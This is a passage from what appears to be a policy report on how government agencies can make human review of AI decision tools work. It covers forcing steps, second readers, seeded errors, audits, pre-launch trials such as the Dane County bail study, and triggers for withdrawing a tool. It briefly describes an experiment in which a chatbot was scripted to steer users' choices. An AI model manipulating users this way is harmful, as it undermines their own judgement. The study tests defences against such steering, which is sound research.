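Forcing steps undid a little under half of the damage from wrong suggestions. But they didn't raise overall accuracy, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. The averages imply that, for meals the AI got right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one. If those rates held for a tool that errs in 5% of cases, the forcing step would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. This is a rough inference from rounded figures, but a good reason to test a forcing step on the agency's own tool before requiring it everywhere.

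The three forcing steps did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that recording a judgement works better than a short delay. People who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. An agency that picks a screen based on staff preference may therefore pick the one that misleads staff most.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the forcing steps helped everyone equally. They divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the steps raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best substitute) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups got much better at finding the ingredient, so the benefits were unequal mainly on the harder task.

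Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. Showing only part of the AI's explanation, so that people had to work out the rest, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing steps did not reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?*, which classifies the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing steps made automation bias worse in some studies.

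Asking for a provisional judgement can fail if a busy official enters "deny" on every file to get to the next screen. The agency can detect this by checking whether her first entries vary from case to case. She can also take her first entry too seriously. The Douglas County teams discussed each report before they opened the risk score, then explained away most scores that didn't match their judgement. One remedy is to have the official record what she is unsure about as well as what she thinks, so that she can use the output to address those doubts.

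Some forensic laboratories use a stricter version. An examiner writes down the features of the fingerprint from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, and the laboratory limits how far she can revise those notes afterwards. A benefits agency could similarly keep the official's provisional entry in the record and require her to record any change in a second field.

The main drawback is the added reading time. Five extra minutes on each of 10,000 cases comes to about 830 hours. To save time, the agency could require the step in only some cases, chosen by type of claim or at random so that the extra screen doesn't reveal the tool's answer.

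### Evidence and reasons

An agency can also require the official to cite the page that supports each finding the result depends on. In the driver's case, an official who wants to accept "deny" would have to find evidence that he can sit for most of the day, and she would probably notice the 2 when she got to the letter. This only works if she looks for the page herself, because if the tool fills in "page 212", she can accept the citation as quickly as the recommendation.

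The same rule should apply whether she agrees or disagrees with the tool. The Home Office, by contrast, reportedly asks for reasons only when an official rejects a suggestion. Even with the same rule for both, agreeing is easier because she can copy the tool's explanation. A more specific question helps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested different questions on people writing with an AI's help. Questions about the AI's assumptions reduced overreliance without adding mental effort, while a type of question that users considered more helpful reduced it less. For the driver, the screen might ask how long the recommendation assumes he can sit, and where the file records this.

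An agency shouldn't assume that requiring reviewers to write something will make them think. In the main experiment in *AI Watchdog*, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer their choices. People who got no warning went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those warned at the moment of steering. But requiring people to write a reply to the warning had no detectable benefit over giving no warning at all. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and resisting a chatbot's persuasion differs from checking a file.

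Writing reasons also takes time, though the agency can save some of it by using the same text to explain the decision to the claimant.

Reasons tend to become boilerplate because cases resemble each other. An official writes a good sentence for one claim, pastes it into the next similar one, and eventually pastes it into a claim it doesn't fit. Templates speed this up. In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), a US appeals court criticised a stock paragraph in Social Security's disability decisions. The paragraph rejected claimants' statements about their symptoms to the extent that they conflicted with the assessment "above" of their capacity for work, but in the decision before the court, that assessment came later. The reasoning was also backwards, because a judge often has to decide whether to believe a claimant before assessing what she can do.

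The cheapest way for an agency to look for boilerplate is to remove the standard legal paragraphs, which are supposed to be identical, and have software measure how much of the remaining text also appears in the same official's other decisions. But this check is becoming less useful because a language model can word the same empty reason differently every time.

A matching test is harder to cheat on. A colleague receives one of an official's written reasons and four files with the same outcome, and has to say which file the reason belongs to. Someone who guesses will be right 25% of the time. If colleagues match 90 reasons out of 100, the official is writing about the case in front of her, but if they match only 30, her reasons are nearly useless. The agency can also check whether a sample of cited pages supports the finding. Viewing logs can provide evidence that an official never opened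 a page she cited, though opening a page doesn't prove that she read it.

### A second reader

After the official decides, a second person can decide the same case without seeing the first decision or the tool's output. If each reader misses 40% of the tool's errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The misses will rarely be completely unrelated, though. In every row below, each reader alone misses 40%:

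| How the readers' misses are related | Errors that both miss |
|---|---:|
| Unrelated | 16% |
| Half the errors are easy (each reader misses 10%) and half are hard (each misses 70%) | 25% |
| The same output misleads both readers on 30% of errors, and each misses one in seven of the rest | 31% |
| The second reader copies the first | 40% |

The second reader has to start from the file, without seeing the output or the first decision, because this prevents the last two situations. It doesn't help with the second row, because a bad scan is hard for anybody to read. It also doesn't help if both readers follow the same bad rule, as Michigan's staff did when they averaged wages over a quarter.

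The 16% figure also holds only if someone settles every disagreement correctly. The readers will disagree on 48% of the errors. If a third person settles only four out of five of those disagreements correctly, about 26% of the errors will remain instead of 16%.

Adding a second independent reader is expensive. Suppose a tool errs in 50 of 1,000 cases. One reader misses 20 of these errors, and two independent readers miss 8. The agency pays for 1,000 extra readings to catch 12 more errors. At 20 minutes per reading, that is about 28 hours for each additional error caught, not counting the time spent settling disagreements. That time may be worth spending to prevent a false finding of fraud, but not to correct a small overpayment. If the agency saves money by sending only proposed denials to the second reader, that reader will know what the first one decided, so the agency should mix in some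 proposed grants.

Two signatures don't necessarily mean two independent readings. Social Security's policy requires two appeals judges to sign most types of decision, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General. If the second judge starts from the first one's finished decision, the result will be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

Agencies also have to choose between a second reader from inside the office and one from outside. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a US body that advises agencies on procedure, write that insiders know the work but may hesitate to criticise a friend or a boss. Outsiders are more independent but often know less, and adjudicators may not trust them. Removing the first official's name from the file makes it easier to use insiders.

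Agencies are also likely to drop second readings when they get busy. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that the appeals office of the US immigration service cut back supervisors' review of some draft decisions as its caseload rose. An agency that expects surges should decide in advance which types of case will keep a second reader.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a fictitious case with a known mistake, placed in the queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have for years used a similar check called threat image projection. The X-ray software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if she sees a threat. The software then displays a message that the threat was fictitious, or that she missed one.

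This measures how well screeners perform and also makes threats appear more often. People searching images miss more targets when there are few to find, as Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in the experiment described earlier. In later experiments, they found that short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Suppose an official sees 1,000 outputs a year from a tool that errs in 0.5% of cases, so she sees about 5 real errors. Adding 20 seeded errors raises the total to about 25, and she finds out how she did on the 20 seeded ones.

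This may not work as well for benefits files. A screener looks at an image for a few seconds, whereas an official may spend an hour on a file, phone the employer and look up the claimant in another database. A fictitious claimant has to remain believable through all of those checks. The best test file is probably a closed case with the identifying details changed and one mistake added. Several experienced adjudicators should first agree on the right answer.

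The agency also needs rules to protect real claimants:

- Nobody plants an error in a real person's file, even briefly.
- A hidden marker stops seeded cases from triggering payments, letters or debts, and keeps them out of the agency's statistics.
- Phone numbers and addresses in the file lead to the test team, so that no employer or doctor gets a call about someone who doesn't exist.
- The agency adds staff time for seeded cases instead of letting them lengthen the queue.
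- The official treats every file as real until the system tells her otherwise, because a strange file that looks like a test may belong to someone with a strange life.

If an official misses a seeded error, the agency should also check her recent real decisions involving the same problem. If she missed a late medical letter in the test, for example, she may have overlooked others in real cases, and the agency should help the people affected.

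Officials may learn to recognise the seeded cases, perhaps because all of them arrived on a Monday or have no earlier claims, and tell their colleagues. They may also become good at finding only the kinds of mistakes the test team tends to plant. The test team should therefore base its cases on errors found in audits and appeals, and replace them regularly. Seeded cases also can't reveal that everyone misunderstands a rule, because the test team will put the same misunderstanding into the answer key. How many seeded cases an agency needs for a reliable catch rate is a statistical question that belongs with the testing of the review.

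### Random audits

Auditors look at decisions after officials have made them. Since fiscal 2011, the Social Security Administration (SSA) has reviewed randomly selected favourable hearing decisions before it pays the claimant. According to the SSA's Office of the Inspector General, the agency reviewed 1.6% of them in fiscal 2014 and 2015. The reviewers can confirm, change or reverse a decision, or send it back to a judge.

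A wrongful grant has only a 1.6% chance of being in the sample, so the review can't correct many errors directly. Its value is that the agency can use it to learn about the other 98.4% of grants. The review also delays payment to some disabled people who have done nothing wrong, which is a reason to keep the sample small and the review fast.

This sample includes only grants, so it cannot reveal wrongful denials. Like flags that appear only on grants, it may also push judges toward denying claims. Ho, Marcus and Ray recount that in 1984 a federal court criticised an earlier Social Security programme for its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". A fairer audit would also sample denials, including those nobody appealed.

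A purely random sample spends most of its time on easy cases. Suppose that 500 of an agency's 10,000 decisions involve conflicting medical evidence and that 20% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. A random sample of 200 would contain about 10 of the difficult cases and about six errors in total. If the agency instead drew 100 at random from each group, it would find about 22 errors. It could still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group by its share of all decisions:

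0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%

Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that under stratified sampling, adjudicators may concentrate on the kinds of case they expect auditors to pick and neglect the others. To discourage this, the agency should choose part of the sample purely at random.

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, provides the best test of whether such reviews improve decisions. For more than 15 years, staff attorneys in its quality programme read a random 5% of draft decisions and wrote to the judge about any error, so that the judge could fix it before issuing the decision. Because the selection was random, Ho and other colleagues could compare the reviewed cases with the rest in a 2019 study.

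The reviews had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed reviewed decisions about as often as others, and the court reversed them about as often. Internal records suggested that the programme's design was the reason. The reviews also produced the Board's official accuracy rate, so every error a reviewer reported made the Board look worse. When a programme has to show high accuracy, its reviewers have little reason to look for debatable mistakes, even if the court will later reverse decisions because of them.

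The study is a warning against using audits both to correct errors and to produce a flattering score, but it doesn't show that all audits are pointless. An agency could have auditors report to someone who isn't responsible for the accuracy target, and check their findings against later appeals. As Ho, Marcus and Ray note, the same study found that errors were about as common in decisions nobody appealed as in decisions generally.

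Auditors also need to trace an error to its source, because criticising the official won't fix a faulty model. A wrong decision may come from the tool, the support staff who drafted the text or the official who signed it, so the agency has to keep a copy of exactly what the tool displayed at the time. Somebody then has to act on the findings. By the early 2000s, Social Security had noticed that its judges' decisions kept coming back for nearly the same reasons, and that sending them back hadn't changed the judges' behaviour much.

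### Working conditions

None of these checks will work if reviewers lack the time for them. An official who has to finish twelve cases in an eight-hour day has 40 minutes for each. If the agency adds a five-minute step, she can finish fewer than eleven to the same standard. If the target stays at twelve, she will have to take the five minutes from reading the file.

Many adjudicators already feel short of time. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite a 2008 survey by a government auditor in which 65% of asylum officers said they had too little time to handle cases thoroughly, and 82% of immigration judges called time limits a challenge. In 2013, Social Security capped its judges at 960 decisions a year, partly to protect quality, but that still leaves only about two hours per case, including the hearing. Quality reviewers need protected time too, since production targets at Social Security made it hard for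 its quality staff to finish their reviews.

Reviewers also need training on the tool's known errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in experiments set in a medical context that people warned about an AI's errors and biases were less likely to adopt those biases. In *AI Watchdog*, by contrast, a briefing before the conversation didn't clearly reduce compliance, but a warning at the relevant moment did. An agency could both train reviewers with real examples, such as a 2 that the software read as a 7, and repeat the warning on screen whenever the output depends on a poor scan. Reviewers would soon stop noticing a general message on every screen that "AI can make mistakes".

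In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each, and asked them what the work was like. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for mistakes where they knew the AI was weak, or making sure borderline answers got a fair mark. But some also liked to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is a good reason not to let reviewers choose all their own cases.

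*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Each week the tutors read at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on the assistant's answers. They disliked the repetition and had little contact with the students or each other. Above all, they couldn't see whether their corrections had any effect. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, because he first wanted to know whether the feedback was any good.

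The researchers then changed the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases with colleagues created a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their corrections mattered. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this if nobody acts on the corrections. Neither study measured whether happier reviewers catch more errors, and neither had government officials as participants. Even so, it would take little effort for an agency to tell officials what happened after they reported a fault.

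Officials who are allowed to override the tool also need the time and practical means to do so. An official who wants to override a denial may need to order a missing record, wait for the reply and ask a colleague about a medical term. If only a manager can approve the extra week, or if the official's monthly figures suffer, she will learn to accept the tool's output. Permanent judges can usually ignore such pressure, but many caseworkers and staff attorneys have weaker job protection. An agency can give cases that needed more evidence extra weight towards the official's target, and it can exclude the time she spends on seeded cases and second readings from her speed figures.

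## Testing and monitoring the human review

An agency can add all these checks and still not know whether its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. It has to test the reviewers on cases with known answers before launch, and keep testing them for as long as it uses the tool.

### What to measure

As the earlier formula shows, the catch rate and the false override rate matter most. Agencies more often quote the override rate, which they can calculate without knowing the right answers. As the VioGén example showed, that rate alone can't distinguish good review from bad, even for the same tool.

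Suppose two agencies use the same tool on 10,000 cases each, and it is wrong in 600 of them. Officials at both agencies override 5% of its outputs:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overrides | 500 | 500 |
| Tool errors corrected | 450 | 50 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 50 | 450 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 8% |
| False override rate | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 200 | 1,000 |

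Human review removes two-thirds of the errors at Agency A but adds a net 400 mistakes at Agency B. A sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating because a new software version or deadline may have changed how officials work.

The agency also needs to know how long officials spend on each case, mainly to calculate the cost of each corrected error. The emissions experiment showed that time is a poor sign of care, but a very short time can show that an official didn't read the file, as when they accept a recommendation on a 300-page file after 20 seconds.

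Officials are hard to compare because one may get more difficult claims than the others. To make the comparison fair, the agency can give several officials the same closed cases or assign live cases at random.

Averages can also hide differences between groups of claimants. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in ordinary files but 40% in files with translated documents, and a quarter of all errors are in the translated files, the overall catch rate is 70%.

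Appeals identify some errors at no extra cost to the agency. But because so few people appeal, a low reversal rate can mean either that decisions are good or that claimants gave up. The agency therefore needs random audits to learn how often errors occur.

### The trial before launch

Before launch, the agency should test officials alone, the tool alone and officials with the tool on the same cases. It could take 500 closed claims and have experienced adjudicators agree on the right answers without seeing the tool's output. Each official then decides some claims with the tool and others without it, in random order, and never sees the same claim twice. The agency can easily collect the tool's own answers by running it on all 500 claims.

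Suppose officials alone get 12% of claims wrong, the tool alone 6%, and officials with the tool 9%. A vendor comparing the tool with the officials would advertise half as many errors. An agency comparing officials with and without the tool would see errors fall by a quarter and might be satisfied. The agency needs all three figures to see that the tool helps officials but their review adds errors to the tool's work. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average.

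The Insight audit showed that random assignment is essential. Colorado's trial used it to compare all three arrangements, but only for questionnaires, not for decisions.

Like seeded errors, a test on closed cases can't expose a rule that everyone misreads, and a three-week trial can't show how officials will behave after three years. A test on closed cases also can't work where the right answer depends on a future event. No panel can say whether a defendant would have come back to court, so a bail tool needs a trial on live cases.

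### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, a written promise to return to court. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risks that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

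Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which was next, so prosecutors couldn't time a case to get the printout or avoid it.

The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed preliminary data on 1,891 people from the first 12 months, with a year of follow-up:

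| | Judge without the report | Judge with the report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Missed a court date | 276 (29%) | 282 (30%) |
| New criminal activity | 264 (28%) | 259 (27%) |
| New violent criminal activity | 49 (5%) | 60 (6%) |

The report had little effect overall, though it may have moved decisions about men and women in opposite directions. Among women, 79% got signature bonds without the report and 84% with it, while among men the figures were 74% and 72%. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. By a rough calculation from the counts, the difference between the sexes could easily be due to chance, because only 400 of the defendants were women. An agency that wants to detect unequal effects has to plan its sample around the smaller group.

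### Outcomes that nobody observes

The number of signature bonds doesn't show whether judges gave them to the right people. To count a judge's mistakes, researchers would need to know how every defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. They can't know this for people who were required to post cash bail, because those who couldn't pay were in jail and those who paid had money at stake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes researchers can see.

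Nobody can observe how defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the trial's random assignment partly solves this problem. If 70 of every 100 defendants would behave well on a signature bond, that number should be about the same with and without the report, because assignment was random. If judges without the report give signature bonds to 52 of the 70, the other 18 face cash bail needlessly. If judges with the report give them to 53, the number falls to 17. Nobody knows that the total is 70, but the difference is one defendant whatever the total is.

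The same reasoning applies to Imai and colleagues' counts for new crime. With the report, signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%. Signature bonds without one rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so needless cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. In total, mistakes fell by 1.7 points, but the margin of error is roughly seven points either way, so the report could have helped somewhat, done nothing or done some harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics, also found no significant improvement.

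The judges did take the report into account. Their decisions matched its recommendation in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 76% when they had. An agency that measured success by agreement with the tool would have recorded an improvement, even though the accuracy of the decisions showed none.

No defendant had bail set by the tool alone, but the tool had produced a recommendation in every case. These are the cases in which the judge didn't see it:

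| | Tool recommended a signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge gave a signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge required cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In 659 of the 943 cases, the tool would have made the same decision as the judge, so replacing her with it would not change the result. In another 195, the judge gave a signature bond against the recommendation, and court records show how the person behaved. The outcome under the tool's decision is unknown only in the remaining 89. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had in such cases, and used both halves of the trial to narrow the range.

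The tool alone would have required needless cash bail more often than judges did, particularly for non-white defendants, without clearly preventing more misconduct. Which is better depends on how bad each mistake is. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint, judges alone were clearly better if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. Neither was clearly better at the lower values tested.

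This is good evidence against letting that tool decide, but weaker evidence that judges are better at assessing risk. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of these cases, while judges required it in 25%, so its threshold may account for much of the needless bail. That could also explain why Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who held release rates fixed, found that an algorithm outperformed most judges. The analysis also treats each kind of misconduct separately, so in the results for violent crime alone, cash bail looks needless for someone who would have skipped court.

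An agency can use the same method to screen tools that weren't in its trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, an openly available language model. It also recommended more needless cash bail than judges imposed. Newer models might do better, and testing one on the old cases would put no defendant at risk.

The results cover only about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. Judges who saw the report in half of their cases may have started to think in its terms in the other half, which would make the report's effect look smaller. The researchers counted only each person's first arrest in the study period, partly to limit this carry-over.

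### The IRS and its test calls

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), began testing its staff's advice long before it added software. As Ho and colleagues recount, it opened a telephone help service in 1974, and Congress soon asked its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, how often the answers were right. The first audit, based on a small sample, estimated that about 87% were. The IRS disputed the auditor's later methods and in 1988 started its own programme of test calls, which the auditor checked and found reliable. A test call works much like a seeded error, but does not require adding a fictitious person to a case system.

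In 1989 the IRS tried an "expert system" that guided staff through the questions to ask each caller. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. But the auditor found that the IRS hadn't considered "whether assistors used the Expert System properly, or at all." The figure could understate the software's potential if some staff had ignored it, and if most had, something else probably caused the improvement. The White House budget office refused to fund the experiment further until the IRS did more testing.

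A log of which staff opened the system on which calls would have settled much of this. The refusal also sets a useful precedent because it made funding for the tool depend on a sound test.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, a catch rate of 70%. Another 60 errors would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60), or about 6 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives roughly 57% to 80%. So the reviewers may be missing anywhere from about a fifth to just over two-fifths of the errors.

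To tell a 70% catch rate from an 80% one, for instance before and after a change to the screen, the agency needs about this many seeded errors in each period:

7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

The 7.85 reflects a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and a 20% risk of missing a real one. Telling 75% from 80% takes about 1,100 in each period. Checking whether reviewers fall short of a fixed 80% standard takes only about 140 if their true rate is 70%.

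One reviewer's monthly catch rate is a poor measure of her skill. If she gets five seeded errors a month and her true catch rate is 70%, she will catch all five in about one month out of six, and two or fewer about as often. In an office of 20 equally good reviewers, about three will look perfect each month and about three will look as if they need retraining. Even a full year gives only 60 errors per reviewer, which still leaves a wide interval around each estimated catch rate. Managers should use individual misses for feedback and pool the results to judge the review process.

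Pooling gives the agency less information than the formula implies if the 60 errors are spread over a few reviewers who differ a lot in skill. It can also hide a weakness, since a total of 42 out of 60 might consist of 36 out of 40 typing errors and only 6 out of 20 missing documents.

The false override rate needs a separate test with sound outputs, which has to be larger because wrong overrides are rare. If reviewers wrongly change 6 of 300 sound outputs, the rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. If the tool errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, review adds more errors than it removes once the false override rate passes about 3.7%. Because the interval extends above 3.7%, a test of 300 sound cases can't rule out that the review does more harm than good.

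### Monitoring after launch

Test results from before launch can go out of date. Wisconsin's unemployment agency and Google built a model to help clear a backlog of 770,000 claims during the pandemic. The model either released payments that the agency had put on hold or left them for staff to examine. According to Ho and colleagues, state auditors found that its projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% over six months, although an official said that it "made no mistakes". It isn't clear whether staff would have done better, and some of the variation may be due to chance. But the agency had tested the model only before launch, and it rejected the auditors' call for continued testing, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the model.

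For every case, a log should record:

- the tool's version and exactly what it displayed
- when the official opened the file, the output and any cited evidence
- her provisional judgement, if the process requires one, and her final decision and reasons
- any later correction, with its cause

The agency has to keep these records at least until the last appeal is over, and someone has to read them. Officials should know how managers will use the records, because if they expect a reprimand for not opening a page, they will open it without reading it.

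The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, shows what happens when nobody has the job of reading the data. Its clinical software uses thousands of rules to generate alerts and reminders for doctors. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a hazard analysis to examine how the department manages these rules. This method maps who controls what and what feedback they get, then identifies ways this arrangement could lead to harm.

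There was plenty of data about the rules, but no group actively monitored it or was responsible for keeping the rules useful. Staff could access audit data for only a limited time, so they couldn't study long-term trends. Three or four people managed all the rules, and they learned of faults mainly when a user chose to submit a ticket. The department recorded the reason for each rule when it approved it, but had no formal way to link that reason to the rule afterwards. When investigators traced harm to a patient back to a rule, the team that maintained the rules got no structured feedback.

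Thomas and colleagues recommend giving each rule an owner who tracks changes in medical guidelines, checks whether the rule works and watches for unintended effects. The role has to continue through staff turnover and reorganisations. Their analysis doesn't measure how often the gaps harmed patients. But a benefits agency that waits for staff to report errors can miss them in the same way, because an official who trusts a wrong output has no reason to report it.

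de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, traced a similar gap in an unnamed Dutch city. Caseworkers there use Avola, software that applies welfare law as a set of coded rules, to help decide who is eligible for benefits. The researchers worked with eight people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups to map how errors could occur and go uncorrected.

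In one scenario, a government database holds out-of-date information about a claimant. Avola recommends the wrong result, and the caseworker approves it because she assumes that software that applies the law must be right. The claimant complains, and the city passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. She may correct that decision, but unless someone compares complaints, nobody will notice that the same fault affects other people or ask the developer to fix it.

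The scenario is hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations in the documents they read. But they did find that the city didn't track error metrics. Its impact assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The developer may have had better figures that the assessment left out, but the city can't detect a rise in errors if it doesn't measure them.

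An agency can label every successful complaint and appeal with its cause, such as "wrong data", "rule misapplied" or "new evidence", and send it to the tool's owner as well as the official. The owner should have to reply by a deadline and search for other cases with the same fault. In Michigan, a handful of appeals might have been enough for such a search to expose the averaging of wages, and the agency could then have reopened the cases of people who never appealed.

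### Deciding in advance when to withdraw the tool

The agency should decide before launch which results will make it withdraw the tool. Once the tool is in use, the agency's budget and staffing will depend on it, and managers will find reasons to wait for more data.

A trigger has to catch a real decline without reacting to every bad quarter. Suppose reviewers caught 70% of errors in the trial, and the agency seeds 100 errors across the office each quarter. It could suspend the tool's recommendations if reviewers catch fewer than 60. If their true rate is still 70%, this will happen by chance in about one of every 80 quarters. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the trigger will detect the decline 97% of the time. But if it has fallen only to 60%, the trigger will miss the decline more than half the time, so the agency should also check the total over a full year.

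A set of triggers for a benefits agency might look like this:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer than 60 of 100 seeded errors in a quarter | Hide recommended actions until reviewers pass a new test |
| A random audit finds clearly more wrongful denials than officials made without the tool in the trial | Return those claims to unaided officials |
| The catch rate is clearly lower for one group of claimants | Add a second reader for that group and look for the cause |
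| Anyone confirms a fault in a rule or data source that affects many cases | Switch off that output the same day and reopen the affected decisions |

The last trigger shouldn't require a statistical test, because one confirmed case of averaged wages is enough to show the method is wrong.

The person who can switch off the tool shouldn't be the manager whose targets depend on it. The agency also needs a fallback, such as trained staff and a simpler process for urgent claims, or switching off the tool will stop its wrong decisions but create a backlog. It also has to review past decisions. If reviewers passed their test in March and failed it in June, the agency doesn't know when their performance declined, so it should recheck a sample of adverse decisions from the whole period between the two tests.
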